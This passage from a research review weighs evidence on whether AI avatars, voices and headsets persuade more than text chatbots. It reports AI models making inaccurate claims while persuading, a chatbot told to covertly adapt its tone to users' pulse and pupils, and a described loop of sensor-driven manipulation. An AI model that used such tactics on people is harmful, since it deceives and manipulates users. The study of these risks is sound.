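Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a doctor to be accountable for medical advice, which a digital copy cannot be. This is sensible, but the experiment is seriously flawed as a test of faces because only the AI videos carried a notice that AI had generated them, as Chinese rules require. People may have reacted to the notice rather than the face. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of enrolled participants for failing checks or taking an unusual amount of time, which can make the groups less comparable if the excluded people differ between conditions.

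In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 American adults to imagine that they had just received a dental implant, then showed them a video of care instructions. The speaker was a real woman, a nearly photorealistic AI woman or a more cartoonish one. To vary the notice separately from the face, the researchers told some of the people who saw an AI speaker beforehand that AI had generated the video. The table gives each version's difference from the real woman, in points on a seven-point scale.

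| Speaker | Likely to follow the instructions | Likely to return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic AI, no notice | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Photorealistic AI, with notice | −0.16 | −0.31* |
| Cartoonish AI, no notice | −0.26* | −0.51* |
| Cartoonish AI, with notice | −0.10 | −0.32* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the real woman.

Without a notice, people were as likely to say they would follow the instructions after seeing the photorealistic speaker as after seeing the real one. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.19 to 0.21, which rules out a large loss. This suggests that the face alone may not explain the result from China. People who saw either AI speaker with a notice were less willing to return to the dentist than those who saw the real woman. The notice itself may not be the reason, since people who saw the cartoonish speaker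 without one were even less willing to return.

People who watched the real woman were already very willing to follow the instructions, averaging 6.52 out of 7, so an avatar could have scored much lower but only slightly higher. They also answered about 4.7 of 5 comprehension questions correctly, which again left little room for improvement, and the differences in understanding between the videos were not significant.

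These results suggest that an AI avatar may be less persuasive when it appears as a professional. A general distrust of AI should affect avatars and text chatbots alike, because users know that both are AI. But a white coat creates an expectation of personal responsibility that a plain chat window does not. An AI that argues for a road charge might therefore be more persuasive as an ordinary character than as a lookalike of a transport expert.

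The avatar's gender may also matter, though the evidence is weak. In a second experiment with 256 people, Benadof and colleagues found that women were slightly more willing to follow instructions from a male avatar than from a female one (6.69 against 6.37, p = 0.05). Men showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Zanbaka and colleagues found a similar pattern with scripted speakers. However, Lim and colleagues cite research in which virtual speakers of the same gender as the listener were more persuasive, so it would be unwise to choose an avatar's gender based on these results.

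### Unsettling faces

A figure that looks almost human can make people uneasy. Researchers call this the uncanny valley because comfort is supposed to rise as a figure becomes more human, then dip sharply just before it looks fully real. This discomfort could cancel any persuasive advantage an avatar gains from its voice and expressions, a risk that text chat avoids.

Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which participants found AI-generated avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces or messages without a face. In their own experiment, the animated future self scored slightly lower for realism than the text version (5.41 against 5.71 out of 7). The difference was not significant, but the moving, talking face did not make the conversation seem much more real. Albrecht and colleagues suspect that some participants noticed mismatches between the lifelike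 face and its behaviour.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn chose soft, slightly animated pictures to avoid uncanny realism, but they did not measure whether anyone found the pictures uncanny. In the dental experiment, the cartoonish speaker was less persuasive than the photorealistic one. People may accept a cartoon whale as a guide to shampoo more easily than a cartoon woman as a guide to surgery. The cartoon's disadvantage on following instructions was smaller, and no longer significant, when people knew in advance that AI had made the video, perhaps because this explained the odd face.

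In the screening experiment, perceived responsibility and warmth significantly accounted for the double's weaker effect, but how natural the speaker seemed did not. Interviews show that some people dislike an avatar's stare. But none of these experiments shows that an uncanny appearance made an AI less persuasive than text, and those that measured persuasion did not measure uncanniness directly.

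### The experiment nobody has run

To test whether giving an AI a body makes it more persuasive, researchers would need at least four groups to discuss the same subject with the same model through text, voice alone, voice with a still face, or voice with a moving face. Hamada and Gu's tool can already produce the last three. If persuasion rose by d = 0.2 at each step, the experiment would need about 1,600 people. If a moving face added only d = 0.1 to the effect of voice alone, that comparison by itself would need about twice as many.

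Such an experiment should include an argument that people initially reject and an action that requires a real sacrifice. The text version should also contain as much content as the avatar version. No existing study meets all these conditions. The table lists the existing studies, starting with those that compare an avatar or a voice with text chat.

| Study | Design | Contrast | Outcome | Result |
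|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | 576 people in six random groups | Unnamed avatar with a voice, against text chat | Greener products chosen (0 to 4) | 0.40 higher (0.10 to 0.67) |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Same experiment | Same contrast | Green attitudes (1 to 7) | 0.11 higher, not significant |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 92 people in four random groups | Talking face, against text with a portrait | Connection with future self | No significant difference; only very large effects detectable |
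| Moore and colleagues | 24 people using audio, 32 using text | Each format against an unrelated conversation | Change in belief (0 to 100) | Both formats persuaded; neither shown to be better |
| Lim and colleagues | 60 people in three random groups | Figure in a headset, against text chat | Presence (1 to 5) | Spatial presence 1.22 higher, social presence 0.35 higher; snack choice tested only among headset users |
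| *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* | 21 people who each used both forms | Avatar against text, both in a headset | Interviews about choosing apps | Preferences divided; no measured effect on choices |
| Wang and colleagues | 211 people in four random groups | Labelled AI double, against the real man on video | Intention to be screened (1 to 7) | 0.36 lower |
| Benadof and colleagues | 650 people in five random groups | Unlabelled AI speakers, against a real woman on video | Intention to follow instructions (1 to 7) | Photorealistic speaker equal; cartoonish speaker 0.26 lower |

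## Does conversation change what a body adds?

Text chat can answer questions, unlike a filmed speaker or a transcript, and in large trials it has moved political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. An AI avatar therefore has to improve on something that already persuades well. How much more persuasive it can be depends on why text chat works and on whether people would talk to an avatar for longer, or more often, than they would type to a chatbot.

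### How much text chat persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 UK adults. Language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues in text conversations that averaged nine minutes. In the average version of the experiment, participants agreed with the AI's position 9.4 points more than people who had no such conversation.

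Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI. With OpenAI's GPT-4.5, reading the message raised agreement by about 6.9 points and chatting raised it by 10.5. The back-and-forth may not explain the entire 3.6-point gap, because a nine-minute chat probably contained more arguments than a message that takes about a minute to read. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

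In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport into an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game. People rated the chatbot best, and it made the topic seem more important to them. Players of the game rated their own learning lower than readers of the essay rated theirs, but scored higher on a quiz a day later, so such ratings can mislead.

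Elections are a harder test, since many voters have firm views. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The average shift was ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian magazine. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

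The effects fade gradually. In the UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A referee's report on Lin and colleagues' paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, gives a similar figure of 34% after 41 days. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

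Text chat has also persuaded people more than a video of a human advocate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In one experiment, the AI argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support was 20.3 percentage points higher among people who chatted with an AI than among people who watched an unrelated video. The gain was 13.5 points for people who watched a human advocate in a campaign video.

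This comparison is weak evidence about the medium because the campaign video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take about four minutes to say aloud. An avatar that talked for four minutes and answered questions might have done at least as well as the chatbot.

### Are the facts doing the work?

If text chat persuades mainly by supplying information, a face adds little. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

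That last figure is a correlation, but later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues changed the amount of information directly. They compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in typed conversations about ten UK policies. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14. It then did no better than coached debaters.

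Participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program, also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness than the full-speed AI, although it persuaded them less. Seeming more human evidently did not make up for the lost information. This counts against the idea that an avatar persuades because it resembles a person, though a short, slow message is a very different human cue from a face.

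Other evidence about facts is less clear. Lin's team rated 27 strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of persuasion. However, Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, pointed out that the researchers had told the AI to be polite and factual, so it was unsurprising that the AI behaved that way. Lin's team also tried forbidding the AI to use facts, but Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general.

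In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues found that telling models to use facts made some more persuasive and others less. The table shows by how many percentage points each model raised support for its side in the second experiment.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
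| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but an earlier model, GPT-4.1, showed a similar and statistically clearer drop. GPT-5 did best when it could choose its own approach, which often included urging people to take action, such as signing a petition. Across all the chats, calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. The AI may simply have urged action more often when users were already changing their minds. Even so, information is probably not the only thing that makes text chat persuasive, so a body could add more than the UK results suggest.

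Telling a model to persuade with facts can also make it less accurate. Across the UK experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checks. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims were not more persuasive in themselves, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model that makes very many claims may run out of reliable ones.

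People in the experiments with debaters rarely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the impression that the persuader had lied. An avatar's voice could make claims harder to check, because listeners can't reread speech, but readers were already so poor at spotting errors that the difference may be small.

### Why a body may add little

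A body may add only a little to a chat, partly because the text is already persuasive. Video roughly doubled the tiny effect of the political transcripts that Wittenberg and colleagues tested. If a body doubled the effect of a ten-point chat, the result would be 20 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that even the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions they tested would produce only 15.9 points in text. A fixed gain of about 2 points, like the one from video, seems more likely than a doubling.

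Building rapport has not made persuasion much more effective so far, though rapport is what a face would most obviously improve. The UK experiments tested eight strategies, including deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning method in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them. It did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. This could be because typed sympathy is unconvincing, in which case a face would help. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study of video conversations in which high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not increase persuasion either.

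In the same experiments, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. But the canvassers had to type, and they had probably learned their trade mostly by talking. The result shows that AI is better at persuasion by text, but not how much being physically present adds for a skilled human persuader.

Speech also carries fewer words than text. Suppose an AI voice speaks 150 words a minute and a user reads 238. In five minutes,

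voice: 5 × 150 = 750 words

text: 5 × 238 = 1,190 words.

The experiment with the slowed AI allows a rough estimate of what this difference would cost. The full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the slowed one about 350, and the cut reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If every cut of the same proportion costs the same amount, then going from 1,190 words to 750 would cost

4.2 × ln(1,190 / 750) / ln(1,900 / 350) ≈ 1.1 points.

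That would cancel about half of a two-point gain from the face and voice. The true loss may be smaller, because the slowed AI also made people wait a minute and a half before each reply, which a speaking AI would not do. The slowed AI also fit more claims into each hundred words than the full-speed AI did, and a speaking AI could do the same.

In a conversation the user also needs time to reply, and speaking is faster than typing. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical chatbot wrote 757 words and the typical participant 68. Reading the chatbot's words at 238 a minute would take 3.2 minutes, and writing 68 words at the debaters' pace, about 34 a minute including time to think, would take another 2. Speaking both sides at 150 words a minute would take 5.5 minutes, only slightly longer than the 5.2 for text. Speech is much slower only when the AI is much wordier. The 1,900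 words of the full-speed AI would take nearly 13 minutes to say, compared with 8 to read.

### From an advertisement to a conversation

A body may add more persuasive force in conversation because a conversational AI can do things that advertisements and scripted speakers could not. The table compares a short film supporting a road charge with an AI that argues for the same charge.

| | Advertisement | Conversing AI | What a body might change |
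|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The film-makers | The reader in text; in speech the AI, though the user can interrupt | Users lose the chance to reread |
| Objections | Nobody answers them | The AI answers them as they come up | A face can show attention, or make it awkward to disagree |
| What credibility rests on | The advertiser, the presenter and the realism of the pictures | What users think the AI knows, whose side they think it is on, and how well it answers | The AI may seem warmer, or less objective |
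| Length of contact | Usually under a minute | Several minutes, perhaps every day | People may stay longer and come back |

The row on objections suggests that a body's effect could depend on how good the AI's answers are. A viewer who wonders where the cars will go gets no answer from the film, so the film benefits if the feeling of being at the junction stops the question from arising. An AI with a good answer has less need of that effect, but one without a good answer could still use it, which fits the earlier finding that presence helped weak arguments. A body could therefore add little to an honest case for the road charge and more to a poor one.

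Responsiveness could also make an avatar's body more persuasive. Scripted virtual speakers gained social presence when their gaze and movements responded to the listener, and in a conversation an avatar can also respond to what the user says. It could look puzzled at an unclear objection or nod at a fair one. This is only a prediction, and an avatar that nods at the wrong moment may be less persuasive than no avatar.

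Credibility is harder to predict. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that it depends on what users think the AI is. Someone who imagines that it draws on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks it has a political bias may resist before it makes any argument. Advertisers can gain trust by using a familiar presenter, but an AI that people trust because it seems like an impartial machine could lose some of that trust if it is given a face.

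Users also attribute human failings to AI. Wardle and colleagues examined chats with DebunkBot, a text chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, and found people dismissing it as gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. DebunkBot had no face, so people can think of an AI as a naive person without seeing one. A body might still encourage such judgements, so a cheerful avatar could make a sceptical user more sceptical.

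A body may matter most for how long people keep talking. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. If an avatar is more enjoyable company than a chat window, it could persuade more people simply because more of them stay to listen. Experiments that pay people to talk for a set time would not detect this effect. But text may hold attention well by itself. Participants in the UK experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they averaged seven.

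Repeated contact could matter even more, because single conversations fade. Suppose that each chat with a companion adds 10 points of support for the road charge and that 40% of any gain survives for a month, close to the figure for GPT-4o. After one chat, support would be only 4 points higher a month later. With a chat every month, the gain just after each one would approach

10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points,

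and it would fall only to about 7 before the next. In practice, later chats would probably add less as the AI ran out of new arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. If the effects do build up, an avatar that was no more persuasive per minute than text could still change opinions more, provided that it brought people back more often.

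### What a change of voice did

*The Sound of Persuasion*, the phone experiment with 4,300 people, shows how much one feature of a voice can matter when the instructions stay the same. Men and women tend to argue differently, so it is hard to tell whether listeners are reacting to a speaker's voice or word choice. All the AI callers followed the same prompt, which largely removed that problem, so any difference between male-sounding and female-sounding callers should come mostly from the sound of their voices.

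The voice made no difference overall, but it mattered for some positions. This suggests that listeners judged the voice and the message together, as they might when a presenter seems wrong for a product.

The experiment compared one voice with another and had no text condition, so it cannot show whether speaking to people persuades them more than writing to them. It took place by phone, so it also provides no evidence about faces. A text condition would be easy to add because the same prompt could be used in a text chat.

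### What a decisive trial would vary

An avatar changes how many words the user receives, and a headset adds a virtual place as well as a body. Comparing only text, voice and face would not separate these effects, but the comparisons below would.

| Effect of | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Word count | Text chat without a limit, against text chat limited to what a voice delivers |
| Voice | Limited text chat, against a voice with no face |
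| Face | A voice with no face, against the same voice with a moving face |
| Headset | The face and body on a screen, against the same figure in a headset |
| Content | Strong arguments, against weak ones, in each of these forms |

Matching the word counts is harder than it sounds, because language models follow length limits only loosely. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues solved this for their slowed AI by resetting the target every day:

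new target = (goal − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected).

Suppose the voice delivers 750 words per conversation, and halfway through the trial the text chats have averaged 900. The new target for the remaining text chats would be (750 − 0.5 × 900) / 0.5 = 600 words, which would bring their final average back to 750. For the content, the researchers could use the method of Alavi and colleagues, whose chatbot kept the session open until it had presented all five facts, unless the user chose to stop.

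The trial would need about 12,500 people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the gain from a face when arguments are strong and the gain when they are weak. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a gain of that size. Online trials of text chat have already enrolled more people than that, so the comparisons on ordinary screens are feasible. Headset comparisons would be harder, since few people own a headset and laboratories can test only a few participants at a time.

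Measuring attitudes again a month later would help to show how an avatar's body persuades. Attitudes that people change without much thought tend not to last as long, so if the avatar's extra persuasion comes from shortcuts such as "this speaker seems nice", it should fade faster than the effect of the arguments. A separate experiment should let people leave and return whenever they like, and mainly measure how long they stay and how often they come back. A trial with fixed word counts has to hold both constant.

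## Can an avatar adapt to the person it is talking to?

An AI avatar can copy a user's smile, and an AI can adjust its tone to the user's pulse, but there is little evidence that either ability makes an AI more persuasive. In an early experiment, a character that copied people's head movements persuaded them more than one that didn't, but later studies mostly haven't found that people like or trust such characters more. In one small experiment, a chatbot that received people's heart rate and pupil size changed their opinions more than one that didn't, although the signals may not have been the reason.

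### The feedback loop

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) makes the fullest case that AI characters are dangerous mainly because they can adapt. The paper concerns augmented reality, which adds virtual objects and characters to a user's view of their real surroundings. These objects do not need fine detail to seem real. People accept a dark room as real even when they can barely see the furniture, but they would stop believing in it if someone's leg passed through a table.

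In Rosenberg's account, the danger comes from a loop with four steps:

1. The AI tries to influence the user.
2. It detects how the user reacts.
3. It changes its tactics in response.
4. It repeats these steps to get closer to its goal.

An avatar arguing for a road charge might detect a frown when it mentions the price, and start talking about children's safety instead. Rosenberg compares this loop of sensing and adjusting to a thermostat, which keeps checking the temperature and switching the heating on or off. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user doesn't take part in the conversation. A customer in a café wears AI glasses that add a lifelike couple to the next table. The couple chat about their new car, and when the customer pays more attention at the mention of the engine, the couple say more about how the car performs.

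The paper shows how existing sensors and AI models could form such a loop, but it reports no new experiment, and its claim that the result could be "the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed" is a prediction.

The thermostat comparison makes this prediction look more certain than it is. A thermostat can measure the temperature it controls, but no sensor measures whether someone is starting to support a road charge. A frown may mean disagreement, concentration or an uncomfortable headset. Text chat also has a simple version of the loop already, because the user types an objection and the AI answers it. An avatar has an advantage only if it learns something useful from reactions that users don't put into words.

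Another of Rosenberg's points holds regardless of how well the loop works. A car buyer can watch a human seller's face for signs of bluffing, but an avatar's face gives no such signs because the software can generate whatever expression suits its purpose, even while a camera records the buyer's own reactions.

### Copying the user's movements

People who copy each other's posture and gestures often get on better, and a computer can copy someone very precisely. Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, had a scripted virtual speaker present an argument in virtual reality. The speaker either repeated the listener's own head movements four seconds later or replayed another participant's, so both groups saw natural movements. The speaker was more persuasive, and listeners rated it more favourably, when it copied them.

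According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 69 students took part, and the analysis left out eight who noticed the mimicry. This could have exaggerated the effect, because it removed the most observant students, who may also have been the most suspicious, only from the mimicry group. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.7 or more. If the true effect is smaller, a study of this size will usually either miss it or overestimate it.

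Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, cite two experiments by Hale and Hamilton (2016) as evidence that virtual mimicry is not always reliable. In the first, 50 people took turns describing photographs with two life-sized virtual women on a projector screen, one of whom copied their head and torso movements. People felt more rapport with the woman who copied them (p = 0.02), but did not trust her significantly more. For the second, with 40 people, the researchers fixed their analysis in advance and found that mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often people followed a character's advice in a virtual maze. The earlier rapport result may therefore have been a false positive.

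People may also notice the mimicry if the avatar copies them too quickly. In the first of those experiments, 11 of 36 people noticed it with a one-second delay, compared with 1 of 26 with a three-second delay.

Gomez and colleagues tested mimicry in an unscripted conversation. Their AI counsellor asked 20 people personal questions in virtual reality. Each person had one short session with mimicry, one with warmer wording, one with both and one with neither. In the mimicry sessions, the counsellor copied the person's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching, usually two to four seconds later. In the sessions with warmer wording, it acknowledged what the person had just said.

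The warmer wording raised ratings of the counsellor's empathy by 6.9 points, from an average of 44.4 (p = 0.01). Copying raised them by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The 95% confidence interval for copying, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −2.4 to 7.9, so copying could have no effect or as large an effect as the wording. The clearest benefit in this experiment therefore came from warmer wording, which a text chat can also use.

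The longer the counsellor copied a woman, the more empathetic she also tended to find it (r = 0.53). But there were only eight women, and the analysis appears to count each of them twice, once for each session with mimicry. That would make the result look more certain than it is. The cause is unclear, because a woman who already liked the counsellor may have smiled more and so given it more to copy.

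None of these characters ran Rosenberg's full loop, because they copied certain movements automatically without checking whether the copying was working. The later experiments measured how people felt about the character, not whether it persuaded them. So they weaken the case that mimicry builds rapport, but they don't directly contradict Bailenson and Yee's result on persuasion.

### Borrowing the user's features

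Rosenberg warns that an avatar could subtly blend the user's features into its own face, because people may trust a face that looks like family. The best-known evidence comes from *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), in which Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues blended voters' faces into photographs of political candidates. Voters tended to prefer the candidate whose photograph included some of their own face, and they did not notice the resemblance.

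The effect was strongest for unfamiliar candidates. Before the 2004 presidential election, blending influenced how independents and weak party supporters chose between George W. Bush and John Kerry, but strong supporters did not change their preference. In another of the experiments, party and policy mattered more than resemblance.

An AI avatar is like an unfamiliar candidate because new users have no earlier impression of it. But it argues for several minutes, and what it says may matter more than its face, as policy did for the candidates. Lim and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's response to characters with faces like their own depended on how helpful the characters were.

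Lim and colleagues' own experiment with an AI health coach tested a much cruder form of resemblance by matching the coach's gender to the user's. Men rated male coaches 1.6 points higher than female coaches on a seven-point scale of how much the coach looked like them. People still did not like a coach of their own gender more, but this is weak evidence about blended faces. An experiment that blended users' faces into a talking avatar would be a better test.

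### Reading the pulse and pupils

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came closer to testing Rosenberg's loop. They had 24 people wear a headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media. The chatbot had no avatar, so that reactions to a face would not affect the results.

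In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much the user's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the user's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions.

Participants did not know about the sensing during the first two conversations, one of each kind. Before the last two, an experimenter told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, but it did so in only one of the two.

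| Outcome | Advantage with sensing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot seemed (1 to 7), before people knew | 1.42 | 0.66 to 2.17 |
| How persuasive the chatbot seemed (1 to 7), after people knew | 0.33 | −0.11 to 0.78 |
| Movement towards the chatbot's view (on a 1 to 7 scale), all conversations | 0.57 | 0.06 to 1.07 |

People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without it. This difference is large, but the interval for opinion change includes effects close to zero.

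The extra instructions may have contributed to the effect. When sensing was on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it was off. The text chatbot in the green-shopping experiment also mostly asked questions, and it had no detectable effect on people's choices. The version with sensing may have persuaded people more because it made more statements, which any chatbot could do without a sensor.

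A preliminary test suggests that the figures changed the replies. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 comparisons when the model had both the figures and an instruction to use them, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. However, Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model inferred emotions correctly, so the figures could have changed the replies without giving it accurate information about the user.

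A better control would give the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate and pupil size. Bailenson and Yee's control character likewise replayed another participant's head movements. If the other person's data worked just as well, the benefit would come from the change in style rather than from responding to the user's own data.

Once people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot an estimated 1.57 points less persuasive. They always learned about it halfway through the session, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the chatbot may also have lowered the ratings. Their opinions did not shift significantly less than before, though with 24 people the study could easily have missed a difference.

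If this pattern holds in larger studies, telling people about sensing may lower their opinion of the persuader without protecting them from its influence. One participant knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." A general warning is hard to act on when users can't tell which replies depend on their pulse.

### What headsets record

Researchers have already used several kinds of headset data in conversations with AI. All of them are ambiguous.

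| Signal | Use in an experiment | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Lip and brow movements | Gomez and colleagues' counsellor returned smiles and frowns | Speaking also moves the face |
| Head tilt and height | The same counsellor tilted its head or slouched | People also shift to get comfortable |
| Gaze | Lim and colleagues measured how long people looked at the coach | People may look at a speaker they disagree with |
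| Pupil size | Wei and colleagues' chatbot used it to choose a tone | Pupils also respond to light |
| Heart rate | The same chatbot used it to choose a tone | Anger, interest and effort can all raise it |

A microphone can pick up tone of voice and a laptop's webcam can record facial expressions, so many of the signals that Rosenberg worries about don't require a headset.

A headset has to track head movement to show the right view, but it can work without the other signals. A user could turn off a heart-rate sensor, for example, and still use the headset.

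Movement data can also reveal who someone is. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, trained a program on recordings of people playing *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Given 100 seconds of a player's movements, the program identified the player about 94% of the time. People's movements may be less distinctive when they sit and talk than when they play *Beat Saber*, and the program can only identify people from whom it has earlier recordings. Even so, a company might recognise a returning user who had not logged in, and connect the new conversation to what it learned in earlier ones.

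### What people tell an avatar

A user's words are usually a better guide than their pulse to which argument will persuade them, and the more the user reveals, the more material the AI has for tailoring its case. If someone mentions that they drive their disabled mother to hospital in the city centre every week, the avatar could honestly explain whether the road charge has an exemption for such journeys, or it could manipulate them by inventing an exemption or playing on their worry about their mother.

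Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025), in *Talking Surveys*, studied how much people reveal to an avatar. They had 80 people in the UK complete a questionnaire about either their personality or everyday lapses such as forgetting names. An AI interviewer asked follow-up questions, either as a photorealistic talking avatar or as a text chatbot. People gave the avatar about 29 words per reply and the chatbot about 14.

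Speech alone could explain this difference, because people spoke to the avatar and typed to the chatbot. The average reply took 15 seconds to say and 22 seconds to type. The approximate speeds were therefore

speaking: 29.3 words / 15.3 seconds ≈ 115 words a minute

typing: 14.3 words / 22.0 seconds ≈ 39 words a minute.

People spent less time answering the avatar but produced words about three times as fast. A voice assistant without a face might have received equally long answers, but the study did not include one.

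Longer answers also did not clearly contain more personal information. Replies to the avatar averaged 1.68 personal details and replies to the chatbot 1.32, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But 17% of replies to the avatar contained more than two, compared with 6% of replies to the chatbot. A few talkative users could therefore give an avatar much more personal information to adapt to, even if the typical user doesn't.

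People may also be more guarded about sensitive subjects. Krajcovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and Broadbent in which humanlike characters made people more willing to talk about themselves but less willing to share sensitive health information. Neither experiment involved persuasion, and users may reveal less to an avatar if they know it is designed to change their minds.

Of the 40 people who used the avatar, 18 would have liked to switch to text and 13 wanted to stay with voice. An avatar that collects more information from each reply would lose that advantage if people chose to use it less.

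### Does tailoring add much?

Studies of text persuasion give reason to doubt that better information about users would make an avatar much more persuasive. Wei and colleagues cite two large studies, including the UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, that found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals when the general instructions were already strong. But Wei and colleagues also cite research in which messages tailored to people's personality or values sometimes did better than generic ones, and in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

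Tailoring adds little when the same argument works well for nearly everyone. Suppose an avatar is arguing for a road charge, and half its users are drivers. It can say the charge would cut journey times or clean up the air. The invented figures below show how many points of support each approach adds.

| Approach | Drivers | Non-drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey times for everyone | 10 | 8 | 9.0 |
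| Clean air for everyone | 7 | 9 | 8.0 |
| The best argument for each person | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| The AI's guess at the best argument, right 70% of the time | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Even perfect tailoring gains only half a point over the best general argument. Tailoring that is right 70% of the time does slightly worse than talking to everyone about journey times. In this example, tailoring helps only if the AI guesses right more than 75% of the time. It would help more if the two groups responded very differently, for instance if an argument that persuaded drivers annoyed everyone else.

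The large trials do not show what sensors could add. Tailoring usually relies on facts known before the conversation, such as age or political party, which are poor predictors of how someone will react to a particular sentence. Reactions that sensors detect during the conversation may be more useful, but only if they provide information beyond what users say or type.

Adjusting the AI's manner may also affect people's feelings more than their decisions. Wei and colleagues describe two studies by Genç and colleagues in which chatbots asked for charitable donations. Changing the chatbot's emotional language or personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they felt, but didn't consistently affect whether they donated.

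Tailoring could become more effective over time. Rosenberg points out that a company could record which tactics work on a person across many conversations, even if the person thinks they are meeting different characters. In the example above, if five independent guesses each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Following the majority would raise the average gain to about 9.2 points, slightly above the 9.0 from using one argument for everyone. An avatar that talks to someone every day would have many more chances to learn, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how much more persuasive this would make it.

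## How large a manipulation risk do the findings predict?

A virtual-reality headset probably makes a message about 5 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, which is less than the effect of a text chatbot alone. The gain from an avatar on an ordinary screen is much less certain and could be anywhere from zero to 10 points or more. Neither figure measures manipulation, and the harm from such a gain depends on what the AI argues for, who is listening, how many people it reaches and what protection they have.

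### A forecast from two correlations

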